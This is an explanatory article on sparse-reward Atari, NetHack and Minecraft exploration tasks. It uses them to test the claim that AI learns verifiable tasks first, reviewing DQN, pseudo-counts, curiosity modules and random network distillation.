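# Sparse-reward exploration games and the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first

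## The claim that checkable tasks are learned first, and the four games that test it

Sparse-reward exploration games are computer games in which a player must take many correct actions before the score changes. AI researchers use them to test whether a program can find a rewarding course of action by itself. Four have been used this way for years: the Atari games *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, the dungeon game *NetHack*, and the task of mining a diamond in *Minecraft*.

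According to a claim from 2025, AI first learns verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose attempts a program can score automatically, quickly and reliably. The four games test this claim because a program can score them all automatically, yet they were hard for AI to learn. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, failed at all four for years while it mastered many other games.

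### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, on the consequences of its own actions. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In each game, the agent receives the current screen and picks one of 18 actions, each a joystick position with or without the button pressed. The emulator runs the game forward and returns a new screen and a reward, usually the change in score since the previous frame. An episode is one play of the game, from reset to end.

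The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, often by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, or estimates future reward, and those estimates are used to choose actions.

At the start the policy is arbitrary, so the agent acts more or less at random. If some random actions earn a reward, training makes them more likely. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, point out that this works well only when rewards are frequent enough for random actions to find them. Exploration means trying actions with unknown results in order to find reward, and no agent can do it exhaustively. With 18 actions available on each of 60 frames a second, Bellemare and colleagues estimate that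 looking one second ahead would take about 10^75 simulation steps.

A dense reward makes exploration easy. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent that pressed buttons at random in the Atari game *Asterix* averaged 288 points, compared with 620 for a human beginner. Some random episodes score higher than others, and an agent can learn from the difference.

A sparse reward is zero for almost every action and almost every early attempt. By Salimans and Chen's figures, random play in *Montezuma's Revenge* earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Until a learner earns its first reward, all its attempts have scored zero, so it can't use the score to tell which were better.

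Rewards can also be deceptive, meaning that their early signals lead the learner away from the best result. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) use the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors, where the reward is sparse because survivors are few. Suppose the designers add a seemingly sensible penalty for damage to the robot. Early exploration is much more likely to end in damage than in a rescue, so the robot may learn to stay put. Atari *Tennis* is somewhat similar, because an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point but only quite simple behaviour to avoid losing one. Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent that in effect refused to play did better than their learning agents.

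### Verifier's law and Karpathy's version

The AI researcher Jason Wei named the claim "verifier's law" in July 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) first observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but very little time to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a programming exercise.

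From this Wei derives verifier's law, which holds that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to "how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that a task has five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
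3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Wei bases the law on how neural networks are trained. A network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, and fast, accurate checking lets training make a great many adjustments that each carry a lot of information. He also points out that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He acknowledges that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

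Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, the ability to rank several solutions to the same problem, because they mark each answer right or wrong. Wei answers that averaging these marks over many examples produces a continuous reward. If each mark is a 0 or a 1, a model that solves 12 problems out of 100 has an average reward of 0.12, which rises to 0.15 if further training brings it to 15 problems. This average ranks versions of a model across many problems, which is slightly different from the property as he words it. It also can't start to climb until some attempts succeed.

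The law predicts that the more checkable a task is, the easier it should be to train AI on it. It also predicts that AI will eventually solve such tasks, and Wei gives a rough date: he expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". If AI mastered a task only after a decade of hard work, that would count against the prediction about ease but not against the prediction that AI would eventually succeed.

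One of OpenAI's founders made a closely related claim in a blog post of 17 November 2025. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, asks which feature of a job best predicts whether computers will take it over. In the 1980s, he argues, the answer was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers had to write every step by hand. Now people state an objective and let training search for a neural network that meets it, so the most predictive feature is whether a program can verify the result. The underlying question for him is how far an AI can "practice" the task, and practice puts three demands on the environment:

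- It must be resettable, so that the learner can start a new attempt.
- It must be efficient, so that the learner can make a lot of attempts.
- It must be rewardable, so that some automated process can reward any particular attempt.

Karpathy writes that "tasks that are verifiable progress rapidly", possibly beyond the level of top experts, and gives mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer as examples. Other tasks lag, and improvement on them has to come from a network's ability to generalise from what it learned elsewhere, or from what he regards as weaker means, such as imitation. His three requirements partly overlap with Wei's five properties. Karpathy doesn't mention continuous reward, and Wei doesn't list the ability to start again, which Karpathy puts first.

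Neither man had old video games particularly in mind. However, a later summary of an interview with Karpathy from April 2026, reposted by the aggregator MarketNews, lists games alongside mathematics and coding among the tasks at which models improve quickly because they can practise them. It also adds a second factor, which is how much the AI companies emphasised a task during training. Karpathy says that an AI generated the summary's wording, so his November 2025 post is the better guide to what he thinks.

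A game with an automatic score is about as checkable as a task can be, so under either version of the claim it should be among the first things AI learns. If AI takes years to learn some of these games but learns others with the same kind of score much sooner, then something besides checkability affects the order, and the history of the slower games may help identify it.

### What the four games ask of a player

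*Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* both run in the Arcade Learning Environment. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) provides a comparable interface for *NetHack*, and researchers have built several for *Minecraft*.

| Game | Goal | What the program scores | Actions to the first reward | Actions to the goal | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Get through a pyramid of rooms, level after level, with as many points as possible | Keys, opened doors, gems, slain enemies | Hundreds, in a precise order | About 13,500 for a game worth 71,500 points | Fixed |
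| *Pitfall* | Collect 32 treasures in a jungle within 20 minutes | Treasures, minus small penalties for accidents | Hundreds | Up to 18,000 | Fixed |
| *NetHack* | Retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and ascend | Rises in the in-game score, at first mostly from kills and from going deeper | Tens to a few hundred | Tens of thousands for an expert, often hundreds of thousands | New in every episode |
| *Minecraft* diamond | Mine a diamond, starting with nothing | In the common version, the first time the player obtains each of 12 items | Around 100 | Up to 18,000 in a 15-minute episode | New in every episode |

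These counts are rough. The Atari counts are based on an assumed pace of one choice every four frames, or 15 a second, which *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) gives for a standard agent. The *Montezuma* total is a conversion of the 15 minutes that Salimans and Chen report for a 71,500-point game. *Minecraft* accepts 20 actions a second, and its first reward, a log, takes about three seconds of uninterrupted hitting once the player reaches a tree.

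The opening of *Montezuma's Revenge* is the standard example of a sparse reward. The character has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder to reach a key. *GAN-based Intrinsic Exploration For Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes taking the key and unlocking a door as the only actions in the first room that earn points, and the doors are back near the starting point.

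That room is one of 24 on the first level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player must visit at least 15 of the rooms and collect three of the four keys to finish the level, and must keep two of those keys unused until the third-to-last room. Opening a door earns points but uses up a key. The game's rewards are therefore sometimes deceptive as well as sparse, because a player who takes those points at every opportunity can run out of the keys needed at the end of the level.

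*Pitfall* is worse in both respects. Ecoffet and colleagues count 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, about one for every eight rooms, and a player can add at most 112,000 points to the score. Pits and rolling logs lie between the rewards, and many actions lose the player a few points. An agent that moves at random will therefore usually lose points long before it finds a treasure, so standing still, which scores zero, looks like the better policy.

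*NetHack* gives early points far more often. Küttler and colleagues define a task in which the reward at each step is the increase in the in-game score, and killing a weak monster or finding the stairs down raises that score. The hard part is going on to win, which players call ascension. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet, escape from the dungeon with it, pass five extremely hard final levels and offer the Amulet to a god. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, reports that a winning game can take up to hundreds of thousands of steps, and it lists sparse reward among the reasons agents trained from scratch struggle with *NetHack*.

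Expert players can also win *NetHack* while deliberately keeping their score low, and Küttler and colleagues think that training an agent to maximise the score is probably not enough to make it win. They still recommend the score as a sensible measure of partial progress. They would call the game solved only when an agent wins ten games in a row, with random characters, in dungeons it has never seen. A program can easily check both the score and the wins, but only the score gives a beginner anything to learn from.

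The *Minecraft* task is to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe or better. The player must cut wood from trees to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and then mine and smelt iron ore to make the iron pickaxe. The common version of the task gives a reward once for each of 12 items on this route, from 1 point for the first log to 1,024 for the diamond. The early rewards come close together, but the diamond is deep underground, in a different place in each world, and the player may dig for many minutes without any reward.

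What an agent has to learn depends a good deal on whether the world stays the same from game to game. Both Atari games have the same rooms every time, and without added randomness the same joystick movements produce the same result, so an agent can get a long way by memorising a sequence. Küttler and colleagues stress that a *NetHack* player is very unlikely to meet exactly the same situation twice. A memorised route is therefore useless there, as it is in *Minecraft*.

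The games also differ in how quickly an agent can practise. Küttler and colleagues ran random players on a laptop and measured about 14,400 steps a second in *NetHack*, 900 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 60 in a *Minecraft* navigation task. At those speeds, a billion steps take about 19 hours in *NetHack* and more than six months in *Minecraft*, although researchers can shorten this by running many copies at once.

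## 2013–2015: Deep reinforcement learning scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge

Deep reinforcement learning first drew wide attention through Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play seven games from the Arcade Learning Environment. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, told it nothing about the rules or the objects on the screen. It received only the picture, the changes in score, a signal at the end of each game and the list of possible actions.

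### How DQN learns

DQN's input is the last four frames it has seen, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame of the table-tennis game *Pong* shows where the ball is, and four frames also show where it is going. The network uses this input to compute a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the discount, γ, as 0.99 per choice, so a point 100 choices away counts for about 0.37 of a point.

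Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′. Training then moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action it could take next. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall, the network can first learn that the moment before the ball hits a brick is worth about one point. The moment before that then becomes worth 0.99, and so on, back to the movement of the bat that sent the ball up. Value spreads backwards from rewards in this way, so there has to be a reward for it to spread from.

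The agent also keeps a memory of its most recent experience, about a million moments, and trains on random samples from it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN played far worse without this memory.

Exploration in DQN is much cruder. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the 2013 experiments, ε started at 1, so play was entirely random at first, then fell to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this kind of exploration undirected, because the random actions don't favour anything the agent hasn't tried.

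### The same console and very different scores

DQN averaged 168 points in *Breakout*, compared with 31 for an expert human, and 20 in *Pong*, compared with −3 for the human. The seven games did not include *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Pitfall*. DeepMind's second paper on DQN, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and covered 49 games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. Its median result was 93.5% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, but it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

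*Pitfall* was not in that set either, but *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested all four games under one procedure. It also reports scores for four improved versions of DQN.

| Game | Actions available | Random play | Human | DQN | Four improved versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 4 | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 345.3 to 418.5 |
| *Pong* | 3 | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 20.6 to 21.0 |
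| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 18 | 0.0 | 4,753.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 in all four |
| *Pitfall* | 18 | −229.4 | 6,463.7 | −286.1 | −356.5 to 0.0 |

All four games are equally verifiable, because they run on the same console and the same software reads their scores automatically. The scoring also wasn't designed with learning programs in mind. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says Atari games have the advantage of being made by an independent party, which keeps experimenters' biases out of the test. Writers have since used the comparison between these games to argue against verifier's law.

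The comparison is imperfect because the two games DQN mastered offer fewer actions than *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the number of actions doesn't explain the zero, since DQN also beat the human score by a wide margin in *Boxing* (88.0 to 12.1) and *Road Runner* (39,544 to 7,845), which offer the same 18 actions.

### From the start to the first key

To reach the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must take a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, get past a skull, and then take a third ladder. A long fall or a touch of the skull kills the character and puts it back at the start. Even where there is no danger, a random player makes slow progress because it climbs back up a ladder about as often as it climbs down.

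Salimans and Chen write the chance of reaching the key as a product of five probabilities, one for each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a random player got through each stage once in ten tries. No single stage would be very hard, but the player would reach the key only once in 100,000 tries. An agent that became twice as good at the rope would reach the key twice as often, but nearly all its attempts would still score zero.

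DQN's exploration method makes it even less likely that the agent will take a long series of actions the network doesn't already favour. With 18 actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes a particular unfavoured action about once in 180 choices, and a specific sequence of three such actions about once in 5.8 million tries. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) still give much the same diagnosis in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*: random exploration is unlikely to find a reward in a reasonable time if the path to it is long and specific.

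### The arithmetic of a first success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt earns the reward. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the learner has to wait 1/p attempts on average for the first one. An average wait is no guarantee. After exactly 1/p attempts the chance of a success is only about 63%, and it takes around three times as many to reach 95%. If p is the chance for a learner as it starts, and N is the number of attempts it can afford, the formula gives the task's reachability for that learner.

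A corridor shows how quickly p can shrink. At each step, one action leads forward and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that chooses at random gets through a 20-step corridor about once in a million (2^20) attempts, and a 40-step corridor about once in a trillion (2^40). Over one million attempts, the reachability is about 61% for the short corridor and less than one in a million for the long one.

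Most attempts end after a step or two, so the wait is about 2 million actions for the short corridor and 2 trillion for the long one. Küttler and colleagues measured 900 steps a second for random play in *Montezuma's Revenge*. At that speed, the short corridor would take 39 minutes and the long one 77 years. Salimans and Chen ran a standard learning algorithm on the same kind of corridor, which they call the blind cliff walk, and confirmed that training time grew exponentially with the corridor's length.

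All of this assumes that the agent doesn't improve while it waits, and before the first success it has no way to. The clearest case is that of policy-gradient methods, a second large family of algorithms, which adjust the policy directly. They play N attempts and then change the network's parameters in the direction

g = (1/N) × (R₁ ∇log π(τ₁) + … + R_N ∇log π(τ_N)).

Here τ₁ is the first attempt, R₁ is the reward it earned, and ∇log π(τ₁) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The sum pushes the policy towards attempts in proportion to their reward. If every R is zero, g is exactly zero. Many versions first subtract the batch's average reward from each R, but that average is also zero. The agent therefore plays its next N attempts with the same policy.

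DQN's rule has the same gap. If r is zero in everything the agent has experienced, only estimates of zero for every action in every situation satisfy the rule. More elaborate methods have this problem too. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* notes that methods which derive reusable skills from the game's reward have no signal to build on where rewards are sparse.

This account is slightly too simple for DQN, because random play in *Montezuma's Revenge* does earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At that rate, making all 50 million choices in DQN's training run at random would produce about 100 rewards. But DQN plays mostly at random only while ε is high, during roughly the first million choices, so it would earn one or two rewards on average in that phase. After that, it makes nine choices in ten using Q-values that contain almost no information about where the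 key is.

A lucky success would also have had little effect. The memory holds a million moments, and the network trains on 32 of them after every fourth choice, so it uses each moment about eight times before newer ones replace it. The value of the key would have to spread back over hundreds of choices in those few updates, and with γ at 0.99, a reward 300 choices away is worth only 5% of its full value. These rough estimates from the published settings suggest that a learner needs to be able to repeat its first success fairly soon.

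Scores also depend on where each game starts. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which each game starts from a random point in a human expert's play. With part of the route already covered, random play averages 25 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of zero, and DQN averages 47. Both are far below the human score of 4,182 in the same test.

### Why averaging doesn't help

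Wei's answer to yes-or-no rewards was to average them over many problems. The corridor shows when this works and when it doesn't. If an agent somehow improves from picking the right action 50% of the time to 55%, its chance of success in the 40-step corridor rises about 45-fold. The true average reward rises too, as it must for Wei's argument to hold.

However, training can use only the average over the attempts the agent actually made, not the true average. The improved agent still succeeds only once in 24 billion attempts, so over a million attempts both agents will almost certainly average zero, and there will be no way to tell from the results which is better. In the 20-step corridor, the same small improvement raises the success rate from one in a million to about one in 156,000, a difference that would show up over a million attempts.

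Averaging can still help if the set of problems includes some easy ones. A learner that trains on corridors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps will soon start to earn rewards on the short ones. This helps with the long ones only if the skill carries over. In the blind cliff walk it can't, because Salimans and Chen assume that what the agent learns in one position is no use in another.

### Penalties in *Pitfall*

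The rewards in *Pitfall* are deceptive because small penalties make standing still look better than exploring. Each time a DQN agent loses points, it lowers the estimated value of the action it just took, so it becomes less likely to move.

The scores fit this explanation quite well. Two of the improved versions of DQN averaged exactly 0.0, which is what an agent would score if it had learned only to avoid accidents. When the test began from points in a human's game, the same two agents lost points again (−46.9 and −243.6), so even their ability to avoid accidents depended on a familiar start. *Rainbow* (2017) later compared seven versions of DQN, and none averaged more than zero on *Pitfall*.

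DQN's design probably made the deception worse. Score sizes vary widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. They acknowledged that this kept the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. A treasure in *Pitfall* is worth 3,500 points on average, but DQN would have counted it as +1, no larger than the −1 for one brush with a log.

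Even with rewards at their true sizes, an agent has to find a treasure before it can learn that treasures are worth more than the points lost to logs. *First return, then explore* (2020) therefore treats both sparse and deceptive rewards as reasons to explore far more thoroughly.

### Exploring on purpose

Theorists had already worked out how to do that in small worlds. The exponential wait in the corridor comes from exploring at random, and an agent that remembers what it has tried can avoid it. E³, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, are well-known algorithms from before the deep learning era that do this, and both come with proofs.

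R-max counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. It assumes that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the largest possible reward, and plans the best course of action on that assumption. The agent therefore heads for whatever it has explored least. It either finds a reward there or learns that there is none and changes its plan. E³ instead checks at each point whether the agent can already do nearly as well as possible in the part of the world it has explored, and if not, plans a route out.

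In the 40-step corridor, an agent with such a memory needs at most 41 attempts, because each failed attempt reveals one of the 40 wrong actions, which the agent never has to repeat. More generally, the proofs show that with high probability the agent will act nearly as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. That number is polynomial in the number of states and actions, so it grows like a fixed power of them rather than exponentially.

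This is little help in Atari games, where the states are screens. DQN's input has 28,224 pixel values, and it changes whenever the skull moves, even if the character stays still. Mnih and colleagues define a state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, since one screen doesn't always show everything that matters. By that definition, no state occurs twice within a game. A polynomial in the number of such states is still far too large to be practical, and the counts can't guide the agent because nearly every state it meets has a count of zero. To apply the idea, a program has to recognise when two different screens show much the same situation. Researchers tried to achieve this with novelty bonuses from 2016 on.

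### Rare rewards and hard tasks

Atari games with rarer rewards were not always harder for DQN. Random play also averages 0.0 in *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, but DQN reached 30.8, slightly above the human score of 29.6. In *Private Eye*, random play averages 24.9 points, so early rewards do occur, but DQN reached 146.7 against a human score of 69,571.3.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They define reward density as the share of all possible moves in an environment that earn a reward. Their first environment was a small map with 101 possible moves, three of which led to the exit and earned a reward. They removed up to four unrewarded moves, one at a time, which raised the density from 2.97% to 3.09%. An agent that explored at random for 200,000 steps found the exit less often as the density went up, because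 the removed moves had helped it get there.

This experiment shows that density alone can't rank tasks by difficulty, but the change in density is too small to show that density is irrelevant. The pair's other experiments suggest that it also matters whether essential steps earn a reward. They used a grid world in which several agents must cross laser beams to reach the exit, and an agent can let the others through by blocking a beam of its own colour. Crossing a beam earns nothing. Two algorithms that look for useful subgoals did no better there than a simpler one that doesn't.

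In another version, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam and delayed it by zero to four steps. The reward density was the same for every delay, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

These small grid worlds differ from *Montezuma's Revenge* in many ways, but the game's first room also has essential steps that earn no reward. Awarding a point for each of the five stages would barely change the density of rewards. Yet if an agent passed each stage once in ten tries at first, as in the example above, and reliably after learning it, the agent would need about 50 tries to get the key instead of about 100,000.

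## 2016–2020: Rewarding the agent for novelty

An agent that earns nothing from a game can still learn if it receives some other reward in the meantime. From 2016 on, several research groups tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent's own software computes, usually for novelty, and adds to the game's score. The agent then trains on a combined reward,

r = e + β × i,

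where e is the reward from the game, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets how much novelty counts. Researchers still judge the agent by the game's score alone.

### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has visited its current state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N(s). If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest in the states the agent has the least information about.

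The agent learns from this bonus as it does from any other reward, so the choices that lead to an unfamiliar place also gain value. Two attempts that both score zero in the game can now earn different totals, so the policy can improve before its first success. The bonus for a place fades as it becomes familiar, until the agent again trains mainly on the game's score.

Counting works in a small maze, but in Atari games nearly every screen has a count of zero, which also makes R-max impractical there. Nearly every screen therefore earns the full bonus, even when the agent stands still, so the bonus doesn't favour any direction.

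### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. The estimate comes from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on earlier screens. The paper's model shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicts the probability of each pixel's shade from its neighbours above and to the left, and multiplies these probabilities together.

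The estimate comes from how much the model changes when it sees a screen once more. Let ρ be the probability of a screen beforehand and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this screen out of n̂ in total, then

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count,

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%. If one more sighting raises that to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2, so the screen is still quite new. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. (Real screens have far smaller probabilities, but the formula is the same.) The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which was 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

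Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but the bonus mainly has to rank screens by familiarity.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, half as many as DQN was trained on. One run consistently scored 6,600.

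Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues trained the network on the total reward that followed each action, because DQN alone moves value back only one step at a time. Without this second change, the agent still explored much further than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated, so an agent can evidently find a reward and then fail to learn how to get it again.

Pseudo-counts did not help in *Pitfall*. Adding the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, lowered the average score from −9 to −156 over 200 million frames. This is probably because an agent rewarded for novelty moves around more and so hits more logs.

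A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), tested whether a better density model would improve exploration by using a neural network to estimate the probabilities. Burda, Edwards and colleagues wrote in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that this method and several others had matched the 2016 result on *Montezuma's Revenge* without exceeding it.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

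A program can also measure novelty by how badly it predicts what happens next. Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a well-known version in 2017, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe its three parts:

1. An embedding network turns each screen into a short list of numbers.
2. An inverse model looks at the numbers for two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess teaches the embedding to keep whatever the agent's actions affect.
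3. A forward model takes the current numbers and the chosen action and predicts the next numbers. The bonus is the square of its error.

The forward model makes large errors in unfamiliar situations and small errors in situations it has often trained on, so the bonus shrinks with experience, much like a count-based bonus.

However, experience can't eliminate all prediction errors. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random static. The forward model can never predict the next picture, so its error stays high, and an agent rewarded for errors will stop and watch. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. In a variant, the agent can produce the noise itself by pressing a button on a remote control.

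Burda and colleagues found the same behaviour in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has no television. They ran the game with sticky actions, meaning the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. An agent near the edge of a room therefore couldn't tell whether one more step would take it into the next room. An agent that earned a bonus for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm, a policy-gradient method called PPO, averaged 2,497 with no bonus.

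### Random network distillation

To avoid this trap, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the agent something to predict that involves no randomness. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network starts with random parameters and never changes, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network is trained on the screens the agent visits to match those numbers, and the agent's bonus is the predictor's error.

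The target's output is arbitrary, but the predictor can match it only on screens similar to those it has trained on. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits by training a predictor mostly on zeros, plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of it. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so a coin toss in the game no longer makes the right answer unpredictable.

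RND also lets the agent count novelty bonuses it could earn in later games. If the bonuses stopped at "game over", a risky jump towards an unexplored room might lose the agent more than it gained, so the agent would become too cautious. The game's own rewards still count only within each game, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

Over about two billion frames, or a year of continuous play, RND averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for the average human. One run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, for a best score of 17,500. With more copies of the game running in parallel and 16 billion frames, the average rose to 10,070.

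Without a novelty bonus, PPO scored 2,497 points, compared with DQN's zero. Burda and colleagues note that several other agents also reliably reached about 2,500 without any special exploration method. Two billion frames allow about 490 million choices, so even random play, at one reward per half million choices, would earn nearly 1,000 rewards. More practice and better learning algorithms were therefore enough to get past the first key, but novelty took the agent much further.

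The researchers also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no access to the score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. With the best settings, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. Seeking novelty also raised the score because reaching new rooms in this game often requires collecting keys and opening doors, which earn points.

To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for the end. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving them was too small to make up for the points from opening easier doors, so the agent saved them only rarely, by luck. They concluded that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a long stretch of play. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also kept jumping back and forth over the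 skull and moving between laser gates, perhaps because dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so still looked new.

On *Pitfall*, RND averaged −3.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

RND doesn't entirely solve the noisy-television problem, because an endless source of new pictures keeps showing the predictor screens it hasn't seen. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the game, but it didn't learn to explore. It could keep getting new screens by stepping back and forth.

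Another answer is to reward the agent for how much its predictions improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this in 1991, but Burda and colleagues considered such methods too expensive to run at scale. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, presented a cheaper version, Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next screen. A second estimates how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made in the same situation. The bonus is

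i = (expected logarithm of the old error) − (logarithm of the new error).

If the error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the bonus is about 0.69. If the agent is watching static, the old and new errors are both large but about equal, so the bonus is close to zero. It is also close to zero in familiar places, where the predictions have little room to improve.

In a simulated driving task, Hou and colleagues added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The share of possible states their agent visited fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, while RND's fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods visited more states than theirs, so the method's main advantage is its resistance to noise.

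On *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent began to earn meaningful rewards within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. This is evidence of a faster start but not of a higher final score. Their reconstruction of Never Give Up earned no rewards in 50 million steps, but the original trained for 35 billion frames, so the shorter run is weak evidence of how it would eventually score.

### Do the bonuses help in other games?

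These comparisons often mix several differences, because each group used its own learning algorithm, settings and number of frames. Taïga and colleagues removed most of these differences by adding pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and RND in turn to the same agent, a version of Rainbow, and training each combination for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then used the same settings on other games.

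On *Montezuma's Revenge*, every bonus beat DQN's random exploration and consistently reached 2,500 points. The simple pseudo-counts from 2016 scored about 5,000, as well as any newer bonus. But on five of six hard exploration games, the bonuses did no better than random exploration, and in *Gravitar*, where the player flies a spaceship, they did clearly worse. On easier games, the curiosity module and RND roughly matched random exploration, while the 2016 pseudo-counts did worse in every game but one.

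Taïga and colleagues suggest that researchers had labelled some of these games hard exploration problems only because DQN did badly at them. A stronger agent could do well with random exploration, so earlier progress may have come from better learning algorithms. The study is a limited test of RND because it left out the other techniques that accompanied the bonus in 2018 and used a tenth as many frames. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high score on *Montezuma's Revenge* as evidence of a general solution to exploration.

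### Never Give Up

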